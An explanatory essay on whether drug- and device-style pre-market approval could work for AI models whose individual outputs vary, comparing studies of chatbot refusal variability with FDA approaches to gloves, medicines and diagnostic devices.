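# Pre-market approval for AI systems whose individual outputs cannot be guaranteed

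## What it means to approve a product that sometimes fails

Under pre-market approval, a maker may not sell a product until a public authority has examined the evidence and given permission. Governments use it mainly for medicines and riskier medical devices. The best-known such authority is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose *What We Do* page lists the safety and efficacy of drugs, biological products and medical devices among its duties. Since 2023, some researchers, companies and campaigners have proposed something similar for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) traces part of the debate to a congressional hearing at which the psychologist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI".

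The same prompt can draw a safe answer from a language model once and a harmful one the next time. This makes licensing a model awkward, because a licence, meaning the regulator's permission to release a product, sounds like an assurance that the product is safe. In March 2026 Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times each. In one question that clinicians had rated high-risk, a user who felt out of options asked whether suicide may sometimes be justified. The ChatGPT app answered directly in 34 runs and refused or deflected in the other 66. A direct answer is not always harmful, and Cantor and colleagues point out that a refusal can do harm too. Still, a regulator who had asked once would have seen only one of the two behaviours.

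### Why the answers vary

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The higher the temperature setting, the more often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unusual early word can change the rest of the answer.

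*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how much sampling settings affect refusals. Four small open models each received 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draw). For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the response changed at least once between refusal, partial help and full compliance. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied far more than any others. Responses to requests about self-harm hardly varied, though the set included only 15 of those. Larsen takes this to mean that responses are less stable where the boundary of harm is unclear.

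A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when its temperature is set to zero, which should remove the randomness. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of that batch changes the order of the additions inside the model, so one user's answer depends slightly on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 technical essay from Thinking Machines, reports that a large open model produced 80 different texts when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens,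 after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

That difference is harmless, but the same mechanism can alter results that matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) ran models at temperature zero on twelve hardware configurations, changing only the type and number of chips and the batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. The cause was usually a near-tie between candidates for the next word. In one example, the top two had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%, and a rounding error was enough to swap them.

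Engineers can remove this last source of variation. Thinking Machines used rewritten arithmetic routines to get 1,000 identical texts, though a test workload took 42 seconds with them instead of 26. This would help a regulator less than one might hope, because users seldom send the same input and small changes to it matter a great deal. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocent rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The setting also matters. When Cantor and colleagues asked Claude the question about justified suicide, it answered directly 77 times in 100 through the programming interface that developers use and 3 times in 100 through the consumer app. A perfectly repeatable model would still fail on particular wordings and in particular settings,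 rather than on particular runs, and nobody can list those wordings and settings in advance.

### Three promises a maker could give

A developer could promise a regulator that every output is safe, that failures stay below a stated rate over a defined population of uses, or that it made the product by a sound process, with competent design, checks and records.

The three kinds of guarantee differ in what they require of *p*(*x*), the probability that prompt *x* draws a harmful answer. A guarantee for every output requires *p*(*x*) = 0 for every prompt that anyone might send. A guarantee about the failure rate requires only that the average of *p*(*x*), weighted by how often each prompt occurs in the stated population, stays under a limit, so *p*(*x*) may be much higher for some prompts. A guarantee about process sets no numerical limit on *p*(*x*) and rests on the belief that careful makers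 tend to produce systems for which it is low.

The evidence counts against any guarantee that covers every output. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without using tricks to get round the safety training. When each model gave its single most probable answer, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 1.6% to 63.9%, and even the best of the five, Olmo 3 7B, rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Another program judged the answers, so even a very rare misjudgement would raise the figures for 10,000 answers. The models are also far smaller than frontier ones, so I would not apply these percentages to a frontier model.

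If each use of a product fails with probability *p*, the expected number of failures in *Q* uses is *p* × *Q*, so it rises with use. At a failure rate of one in a million, a product used a million times a day fails once a day on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one failure on any given day. At a billion uses a day, it fails a thousand times a day on average. Testing cannot establish that *p* is zero, because a run of trials without failures only puts an upper bound on the rate (by the rule of three, about 3 divided by the number of trials).

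Before a regulator can limit a product's failure rate, it must decide what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects the number of incidents under three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers that should have been refusals, and the broadest adds gibberish. The choice matters because the models fail in different ways. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse when it should have in 14.14%. Without a definition, neither developer could tell whether its model met a limit of, say, 5%.

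### How the medical glove rule works

Regulators of physical goods rarely demand that every unit be perfect. There are exceptions, at least on paper. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 800* (2025), for example, requires contact lens solutions to be sterile and allows no percentage of contaminated bottles. But section 800.20 of the same part takes a quite different approach to medical gloves.

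The FDA checks medical gloves by acceptance sampling, which means passing or rejecting a whole batch based on a random sample. Staff inspect each sampled glove for tears and similar faults, then hang it from a tube, pour in a litre of water, and look for drops on the outside, once immediately and again after two minutes. A leak counts as a defect unless it is in the top 40 millimetres of the cuff. The number of defective gloves allowed comes from a table and depends on the "acceptable quality level", in effect a percentage, which is currently 1.5 for surgeons' gloves and 2.5 for examination gloves. For a batch of 501 to 1,200 gloves, staff test 80. A batch of examination gloves passes with up to five defective gloves, and a batch of surgeons' gloves with up to three.

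Five defective gloves in 80 is 6.25%, well above the acceptable quality level of 2.5%, so that level is evidently not a ceiling on defects in a lot that passes. The plan allows this margin because samples vary by chance. If the 80 gloves are treated as independent draws, a lot with a true defect rate of 2.5% passes about 98% of the time, a lot at 5% about 79%, and a lot at 10% about 18%. The plan therefore seldom rejects a lot that meets the standard and usually rejects one that misses it badly, but the results for lots in between depend a good deal on chance.

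The FDA openly estimated how many defective gloves would remain in circulation. Its *Medical Devices; Patient Examination and Surgeons' Gloves; Test Procedures and Acceptance Criteria* (2006), which lowered the levels from 2.5 for surgeons' gloves and 4.0 for examination gloves, reports tests on 98,067 gloves, of which 2.4% were defective. At that rate, about 940 million of the 39.2 billion gloves imported in a year were defective. The agency expected the tighter rule to reduce the share to 1.78%, or about 700 million gloves. It also estimated that health workers would still contract about 1.8 cases of HIV and 1.8 of chronic hepatitis B a year, down from 2.4 of each. These infection figures rest on a chain of rough assumptions, as the FDA more or less admits. Still, the agency published an expected number of serious infections and issued the rule anyway, because the benefits of the change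 exceeded its costs.

The FDA tested only about 1.5% of lots. Testing so few can work because a manufacturer that fails a test risks losing more than the lot. The law treats a rejected lot as "adulterated", and the government may detain or seize it. Three failures within 24 months can shut a manufacturer out of the US market, so the agency expected manufacturers to voluntarily hold back about 6,900 of their worst lots a year.

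The definition of failure caused arguments here too. One commenter wanted the water test to last three minutes, because some gloves begin to leak at about two and a half. The FDA refused, citing a lack of reliable data and the need to match international standards, so a glove that begins to leak at two and a half minutes can pass. FDA's *Surgeons' Gloves and Patient Examination Gloves; Defects* (2011), the agency's guidance to its own staff, contains a similar compromise. Any glove with a hole is an adulterated device, but staff enforce the law lot by lot, against a "permissible rate".

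The glove rule is a promise about a failure rate, and it specifies the failure, the population and the limit. It has a great advantage over any rule for language models because the gloves in a lot are nearly interchangeable, so a random sample fairly represents the rest. The uses of a chatbot vary much more, as the difference between Claude's app and its programming interface suggests.

### What makes a regime approval regulation

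Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" only when a regulator requires a firm to test its product before going further, for instance before releasing it, and then uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may go ahead, wholly or in part. Setting a permissible defect rate is different from approving a product, and most gloves reach hospitals without the FDA having tested any from their lot.

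Many other rules govern products without meeting that definition. Registration requires a firm to pay a fee or file a form, but nobody weighs evidence about the product. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the FDA inspects most foods but does not approve them before sale. Disclosure rules can require a firm to report its test results without giving anyone the power to stop a release because of them. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, which required developers of certain models to report safety tests to the government. Liability makes a firm pay after its product has hurt someone. These rules can apply together, as they do for medicines.

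The two parts of approval regulation also strengthen each other. A firm that needs the regulator's consent has a reason to run the tests the regulator wants, to the regulator's standard, and to run more of them than it otherwise would. The regulator can then base a refusal on the results. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the expense of such a regime comes from the experiments that precede the decision, and very little from the decision itself.

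The definition leaves open which promise the tests should support, and proposals for frontier models differ on this point. Supporters of drug-style licensing want a regulator to license models based on measured failure rates, much as regulators license medicines known to harm some patients. Opponents reply that AI lacks the conditions that make this workable for medicines, or that the cost would be too high. Others would regulate how developers make and manage their models, largely setting aside the finished model's failure rate.

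## How drug regulators approve medicines that will harm some patients

A regulator approves a medicine when it judges that, for people with a stated condition, the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms, even if the medicine is not safe for everyone who takes it. The regulator usually has test results from a few thousand people at most, although millions may later take the drug. The US developed this system in stages, mostly in response to disasters.

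### How approval before sale began

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled medicines, but it did not require makers to get approval before selling a medicine. The government had to find a bad product on the market and then go to court to remove it. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed more than 100 people. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The FDA could seize the bottles only because they were mislabelled, since the word "elixir" implied that the mixture contained alcohol and it did not.

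In 1938, Congress required makers to show the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could go ahead if the agency did not object in time. Thalidomide, a sedative, later caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the US market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. After the disaster, Congress amended the law in 1962 so that a new drug needs the agency's explicit approval and its maker must also prove that it works. Regulators need this proof because they cannot judge how much harm is worth accepting without knowing what good a drug does.

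### From the first human dose to the decision

Before testing a new drug on people in the US, a company sends the FDA its laboratory and animal test results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a halt. The agency wants to speed up this stage. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) describes a proposed pilot in which companies would prepare these applications with research institutions such as academic medical centres.

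Phase I trials typically involve 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. Investigators raise the dose step by step and measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug. These trials reveal obvious toxicity but show little about whether the drug works. They can also miss uncommon harms. If a harm affects 1 person in 100, about 45% of trials with 80 people would include no cases of it.

In phase II, up to a few hundred patients with the condition take the drug. The company looks for signs of benefit, chooses a dose and learns the common side effects. These trials are too small and usually too short to establish whether the drug works, and many drugs that look promising in phase II later fail.

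Phase III trials randomly assign several hundred to several thousand patients to either the new drug or a comparison, which is a placebo or an existing treatment. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, so the drug probably caused any difference too large to be chance. Phase III trials can still miss harms that are rare, take years to develop, or affect people the trials left out, such as pregnant women or patients with several other illnesses.

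The company then submits all its results. FDA physicians, statisticians and chemists examine them, often rerunning the analysis from individual patients' data. They sometimes consult an outside committee. The agency either approves the drug for a stated use, with an agreed label, or sends a letter listing what is missing.

### How much proof of benefit the FDA wants

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective. The evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled investigations, meaning studies with a valid comparison and safeguards against bias. It must also allow qualified experts to conclude that the drug has the effect its maker claims. For decades the FDA generally read this as requiring two successful trials. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" from other sources, such as studies of closely related drugs or of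 how the drug acts in the body.

Requiring a second successful trial screens out nearly all the ineffective drugs that pass the first. By convention, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial through luck, and an effective one has a chance of about 80%. Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. If each drug needs one successful trial, about 80 effective drugs and 22 ineffective ones pass, so more than a fifth of the drugs that pass don't work. If each needs two, about 64 effective drugs and fewer than one ineffective drug pass. The second trial therefore also excludes about 16 effective drugs, and it adds the expense of running it.

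That calculation treats the two trials as independent. In February 2026, Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then head of its centre for biological products, challenged this assumption in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They announced a new "default position" of one adequate and well-controlled study combined with confirmatory evidence. Al-Faruque (2026) reports their reasoning in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. If both trials share a poor comparison group or a dubious measure of success, the second may repeat the first one's mistake and give false assurance. Makary and Prasad put the cost of a pivotal trial, one meant to support approval, at $30 million to $150 million. They kept the right to demand more trials where, for instance, a drug's mechanism is vague or the trial measures only a short-term outcome.

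Former FDA officials objected more to how the policy was made than to the idea of a single trial. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked who had been consulted and what data supported a two-page opinion piece. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the approach reasonable but wanted more detail. He also said over half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supportive evidence. Richard Pazdur, the agency's long-serving head of cancer drugs, left in 2025 and later named the policy as one of his reasons, so it was evidently under discussion that year.

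The announcement changed practice less than the headlines implied. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Kaplan (2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to new drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024, and found that from 2017 the most common number of studies per approval was one. Kaplan sees this as a reason to worry about the strength of the evidence.

FDA's revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (June 2026), describes two ways to show effectiveness with a single trial. A company can pair an adequate trial with strong confirmatory evidence, or a highly persuasive trial with confirmatory evidence from the early phases of testing. In its notice of the draft, the FDA explains that it dropped an earlier passage about one trial being equivalent to two because the law always requires evidence besides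 the single trial.

The policy is still unsettled. The guidance is a non-binding draft, and RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports a retreat from policies that Makary had announced in journals, so the June draft is a better guide to the agency's position than the February article. European regulators have also resisted a general switch to single trials. According to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*, a December 2026 trade column, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has accepted single-trial applications since 2001 if the result is exceptionally compelling, but in September 2026 its leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

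### What a trial without harm proves

Trials large enough to show a benefit are often too small to reveal a rare harm. Suppose that a drug causes a certain harm in a proportion *p* of patients, and that *n* patients take it in trials. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A high value of *p* would make a clean result very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time, so the highest value still in play satisfies

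(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three.

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but it could also be 1 in 1,000, in which case 1,000 of every million users would suffer liver failure. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000, the company would need 30,000 patients without a case.

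Regulators accept much looser bounds than this. The ICH E1 guideline, which regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the US agreed on in the 1990s, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. Under the European version, EMA's *Population Exposure* (1995), about 1,500 people in total are expected to take the drug before approval. Of these, 300 to 600 should take it for six months and 100 for a year. The table applies the rule of three to each number.

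| Patients | Time on the drug | Highest rate consistent with no cases | Cases among a million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | Any | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| 600 | 6 months | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 6 months | 1% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 year | 3% | 30,000 |

The guideline itself gives the last of these bounds, stating that if none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event in a year, there is "reasonable assurance" that the yearly rate is no higher than 3%. It also states that testing before approval is not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Japanese regulators accepted less evidence before approval, from as few as 500 patients in total, because they required companies to monitor their drugs after sale.

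The rule of three works best for harms that rarely occur without the drug. It is harder to detect a drug's effect on an illness that is already common. If a drug raised the risk of a heart attack during a trial from 1% to 1.5%, and the trial had 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo, there would be about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. That difference could easily be due to chance, yet among a million users the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks. The guideline therefore allows regulators to ask for larger trials when a drug may add to a risk that patients already face.

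The calculation is also valid only if trial patients resemble later users. A drug that caused no liver failures in 3,000 otherwise healthy adults may still cause many in people who drink heavily or take other medicines.

### Why the tolerable rate of harm depends on the disease

The FDA has no maximum rate of harm that applies to every drug. Its reviewers use a benefit-risk framework, a table that covers the condition, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. For each, reviewers record the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusions. The framework does not combine these into a single score, so the FDA has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

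Suppose a drug kills 1 in every 1,000 patients who take it. If it treats a cancer and cuts deaths within a year from 500 to 400 per 1,000 patients, it prevents 100 deaths and causes one. If it treats hay fever, it prevents no deaths and still causes one. Alternatives also matter, because there would be no case for approving the cancer drug if another drug prevented the same 100 deaths without killing anyone. The same reasoning explains why the FDA lets doctors prescribe natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug that can cause a fatal brain infection, under restricted distribution.

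The stakes also affect how much evidence a regulator wants. Under the ICH guideline, a company may need to test more people when the benefit is small or reaches only a fraction of those treated, as with preventive drugs for healthy people. The FDA relaxes its demands for some serious conditions. In the notice of its June 2026 draft, the agency accepts "somewhat greater uncertainty about effectiveness" in critical settings, because rejecting or delaying a drug that works also does harm. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a February 2026 FDA draft that goes further for therapies tailored to individual patients with rare diseases, for which large trials are seldom possible.

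Some critics think the agency is still too reluctant to approve drugs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that it puts too much weight on the harm done by drugs it approves and too little on the harm done by withholding good ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame. People injured by an approved drug can often be identified, while those who died waiting for a drug usually cannot.

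### Putting a price on each kind of error

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, tried to calculate how cautious the agency should be for each disease by comparing the mistake of approving a drug that does not work with the mistake of rejecting one that does. The conventional limit on the chance of the first mistake is 2.5%, whether the drug treats headaches or cancer. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) traced this convention to quality control in manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product has very different consequences from wrongly rejecting a good drug.

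The working paper sets out the method. It assumes that a new drug has an even chance of working or of doing nothing except causing side effects. It then finds the trial size and pass mark that minimise the expected harm to patients:

expected harm = ½ × (*Nc*₁*α* + *nc*₁) + ½ × (*Nc*₂*β* + *nγNc*₂)

Here *N* is the number of people with the disease and *n* is the number of patients in each of the trial's two groups. The chance of approving a useless drug is *α*, and the chance of rejecting an effective one is *β*. Each person who takes a useless drug suffers harm *c*₁, and each person who goes without an effective one suffers harm *c*₂. The first bracket counts the harm if the drug is useless, both to the public who would take it after approval and to the trial patients who have already taken it. The second counts the harm from rejecting or delaying the drug if it works. Bigger trials take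 longer, so *γ* sets how much harm each extra patient in a group adds through delay. With the value that Montazerhodjat and Lo chose, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group does 4% as much harm through delay as rejecting the drug would.

They estimated *c*₂ from US figures on death and disability, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For *c*₁ they used 0.07 throughout, based on the average harm from medical treatment. Missing a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad, per patient, as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer it is slightly less bad. These are some of the results for the 25 leading causes of death that they studied:

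| Disease | Severity (*c*₂) | Best limit on approving a useless drug (*α*) | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 paper gives slightly different ranges, 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By these figures, the FDA's usual limit of 2.5% is far too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for the least severe ones on the list. Trials for the less severe diseases should also be larger, because waiting harms their patients less.

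The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. If the chance that a new pancreatic cancer drug works were 60% instead of 50%, the best limit would jump from 27.9% to 51.2%, and the agency would approve more than half of the useless drugs it reviewed. Montazerhodjat and Lo call the even odds inefficient where better information exists, and the FDA would often have such information. Its draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with a trial's results, treats the starting odds as information from before the study and not as a subjective belief. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) supports this framing. The model also assumes every useless drug has the same side effects, and it leaves out what might happen to research if companies could sell drugs on weak evidence.

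The percentages are limits on the chance of approving a drug that does nothing, not rates of harm that a regulator should tolerate. A drug that works may still injure some users, and the regulator has to weigh that harm separately.

### Approval first, confirmation later

In 1992, under pressure from the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created a faster route, called accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company can show that its drug improves a surrogate endpoint, an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. A cancer trial might measure whether tumours shrink, which takes months, instead of whether patients live longer, which can take years. The company must then run another trial to confirm that patients benefit, and the agency can withdraw the approval if that trial fails. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially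 Risky Evolution* notes that cancer drugs have long been the leading category on this route, often with a single pivotal trial.

A drug can improve the indirect measure without helping the patient. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that irregular heartbeats lead to sudden death. In a large trial, patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

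Confirming that a drug given accelerated approval benefits patients can take years, and so can withdrawing it if the confirmatory trial fails. The FDA gave accelerated approval in 2011 to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the company contested the agency's decision to remove the drug, which stayed on the market until 2023. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and a quicker procedure for withdrawing drugs that fail.

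## How device regulators approve products with stated error rates

Many medical devices give an answer, such as whether someone has an infection. Each answer is right or wrong, so the maker can count the errors and state an error rate. The FDA has authorised several such devices knowing roughly how often each would be wrong. It now has to decide how to handle devices that use generative AI, whose answers are often free text and can change from one run to the next.

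### Three classes and three routes to market

In 1976 Congress divided medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products, such as elastic bandages, and most of them need no review before sale. Class II covers products of moderate risk, such as pregnancy tests and powered wheelchairs. Class III covers products that sustain life or could cause serious harm if they failed, such as pacemakers.

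Most class II devices that need review reach the market through a 510(k), which the FDA describes as a submission to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The maker often needs no clinical trial. However, a new device can inherit the faults of its predicate, and a long chain of small changes can result in a device very different from the original. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* gives the American Hospital Association's figure that over 96% of AI-enabled devices took this route.

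The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. If the FDA accepts the evidence, it creates a new category with its own requirements, and later makers can use the device as a predicate. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route, in which the maker must show with its own evidence that the device is safe and effective. The FDA "clears" a 510(k), "grants" a De Novo request and "approves" only a premarket approval application.

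De Novo and premarket approval both require "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under the FDA's regulations, a device can meet both parts of this standard without working for everyone. It is safe if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks when people use it as intended, with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in "a significant portion of the target population".

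### A home HIV test that misses one infection in twelve

In July 2012 the FDA approved the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test, the first HIV test that gave people a result at home. The user swabs their gums, puts the swab in a tube of liquid and reads the result after 20 minutes. In the main trial, 5,055 people tested themselves and also had a laboratory test. Of these, 56 failed to get a result at home. The others' results were:

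| | Infected, by laboratory test | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Home test positive | 88 | 1 |
| Home test negative | 8 | 4,902 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test correctly identifies, here 88 out of 96, or 91.7%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly clears, here 4,902 out of 4,903, or 99.98%. A maker can usually raise one by lowering the other, and in the extreme case, a test that called everyone positive would have 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity.

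The FDA had recommended that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity be at least 95%, but the actual interval ran from about 84% to 96%. Trained staff using a professional version of the test detected about 99% of infections, so users' mistakes probably explain much of the shortfall.

The FDA compared the test with what would happen without it. About one in five of the 1.2 million Americans with HIV did not know they had it. The agency estimated that in its first year the test would detect about 45,000 infections, miss about 3,800 and prevent more than 4,000 transmissions. Its outside advisers voted 17 to 0 that the benefits outweighed the risks.

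The forecast depends on who uses the test. A false negative does little harm to an infected person who would never have visited a clinic, unless it encourages them to take more risks, but it may do great harm to someone who would otherwise have taken a more accurate laboratory test. The label therefore warns that a negative result does not rule out infection, especially one from the previous three months, and that a positive result needs confirmation.

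The meaning of a result also depends on how common the condition is among users. Suppose 100,000 people take the test and 1,000 of them are infected. At the trial's rates, the test finds about 917 infections and gives about 20 false positives, so 98% of positive results are correct. If only 100 are infected, the same sensitivity and specificity yield about 92 correct positives and still about 20 false ones, so only 82% of positive results are correct.

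### An eye test with its pass mark set in advance

In April 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, which damages the retina and can cause blindness. It was the first authorised AI system to give a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor.

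The developer locked the software before the trial, so the measured error rates applied to the version it later sold. It also set its performance thresholds in advance, at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, which prevented it from choosing thresholds to fit the results.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at a separate reading centre used more detailed images to decide who had more than mild disease. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had it, and the software detected it in 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. The software correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Both rates were above the thresholds, but the confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to about 82%, so the trial did not show with the usual confidence that the true sensitivity was at least 85%.

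The software missed 25 people with the disease and sent 65 people to a specialist unnecessarily. An unnecessary referral wastes an appointment, while a missed case may go untreated for a year. As with the HIV test, many patients would otherwise have had no test at all. The FDA noted that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year.

### A contraceptive with two failure rates

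In August 2018 the FDA also used the De Novo route to authorise Natural Cycles, a contraceptive app. A woman enters her temperature and the dates of her periods, and the app estimates which days she is fertile. On those days she must abstain or use protection.

The FDA relied on data from 15,570 women who had used the app for an average of eight months. It reported that with "perfect use", 1.8 women in 100 would become pregnant in a year, either because the app wrongly marked a day as safe or because another contraceptive failed on a fertile day. With "typical use", which includes unprotected sex on days the app had marked as fertile, the rate was 6.5 in 100. The women had chosen the app themselves and there was no randomised comparison group, so these rates may not hold for very different users.

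The FDA published the software's pregnancy rates for both perfect and typical use, although the gap between them comes from behaviour that the software cannot control. A woman choosing a contraceptive needs to know how often people become pregnant when they use it imperfectly. Common US estimates for typical use are about 7 pregnancies per 100 women a year with the pill and about 13 with condoms.

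A stated error rate also helps a regulator interpret reports of failures. A Stockholm hospital reported that 37 of the 668 women who sought abortions there in the last four months of 2017 had been using the app. Judging the app's failure rate from those 37 pregnancies requires knowing how many women used it. Sweden's Medical Products Agency investigated and concluded in 2018 that the pregnancies were in line with the failure rate the company had stated.

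### When nobody knows the probability of failure

For each of these three devices, the FDA had an error rate measured in hundreds or thousands of people. Manufacturers often have no such figure, particularly for software faults. Two international standards set out what they should do in that case.

ISO 14971, whose current edition dates from 2019, covers risk management for all medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The manufacturer decides in advance what risks are acceptable, identifies the ways its device could hurt someone, and reduces the risks. It should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures such as alarms, and rely on warnings last. The risk that remains is called residual risk. If it exceeds the manufacturer's limit and further reduction is not practicable, the manufacturer may still accept it if the medical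 benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer must also judge all the residual risks together and tell users about the significant ones.

The standard sets no universal limit on risk. If the probability of a hazard is unknown, the manufacturer must still list the possible consequences and use them to judge the risk. In practice, this means relying mainly on how severe the harm could be.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, is stricter: its 2006 text required manufacturers to assume a 100 per cent probability of software failure when a failure could create a hazard. Engineers can estimate how often a part will fail from wear, but a software fault is a design mistake that causes a failure whenever the right conditions occur. A 2015 amendment kept the assumption for deciding how carefully a manufacturer must develop the software, but gave more weight to safeguards outside the software.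 A second edition was still in draft in 2025.

If a software fault in a drug pump could cause a fatal overdose, the manufacturer must assume that the fault will occur. If a separate mechanical valve keeps the flow at a safe level, the software can go in class A, the least demanding of the standard's three safety classes (which are different from the FDA's device classes). Without the valve, it goes in class C, which requires the most thorough design work and testing.

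A developer could apply the same reasoning to a language model by assuming that it will sometimes give a dangerous answer and showing that something else prevents the harm. But when a chatbot advises a patient at home, there is often no safeguard to catch a wrong answer before the patient acts on it.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency stressed that the paper was neither draft nor final guidance and did not address whether the ideas fell within the agency's existing legal powers. The law firm Covington estimates in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could be months or years away.

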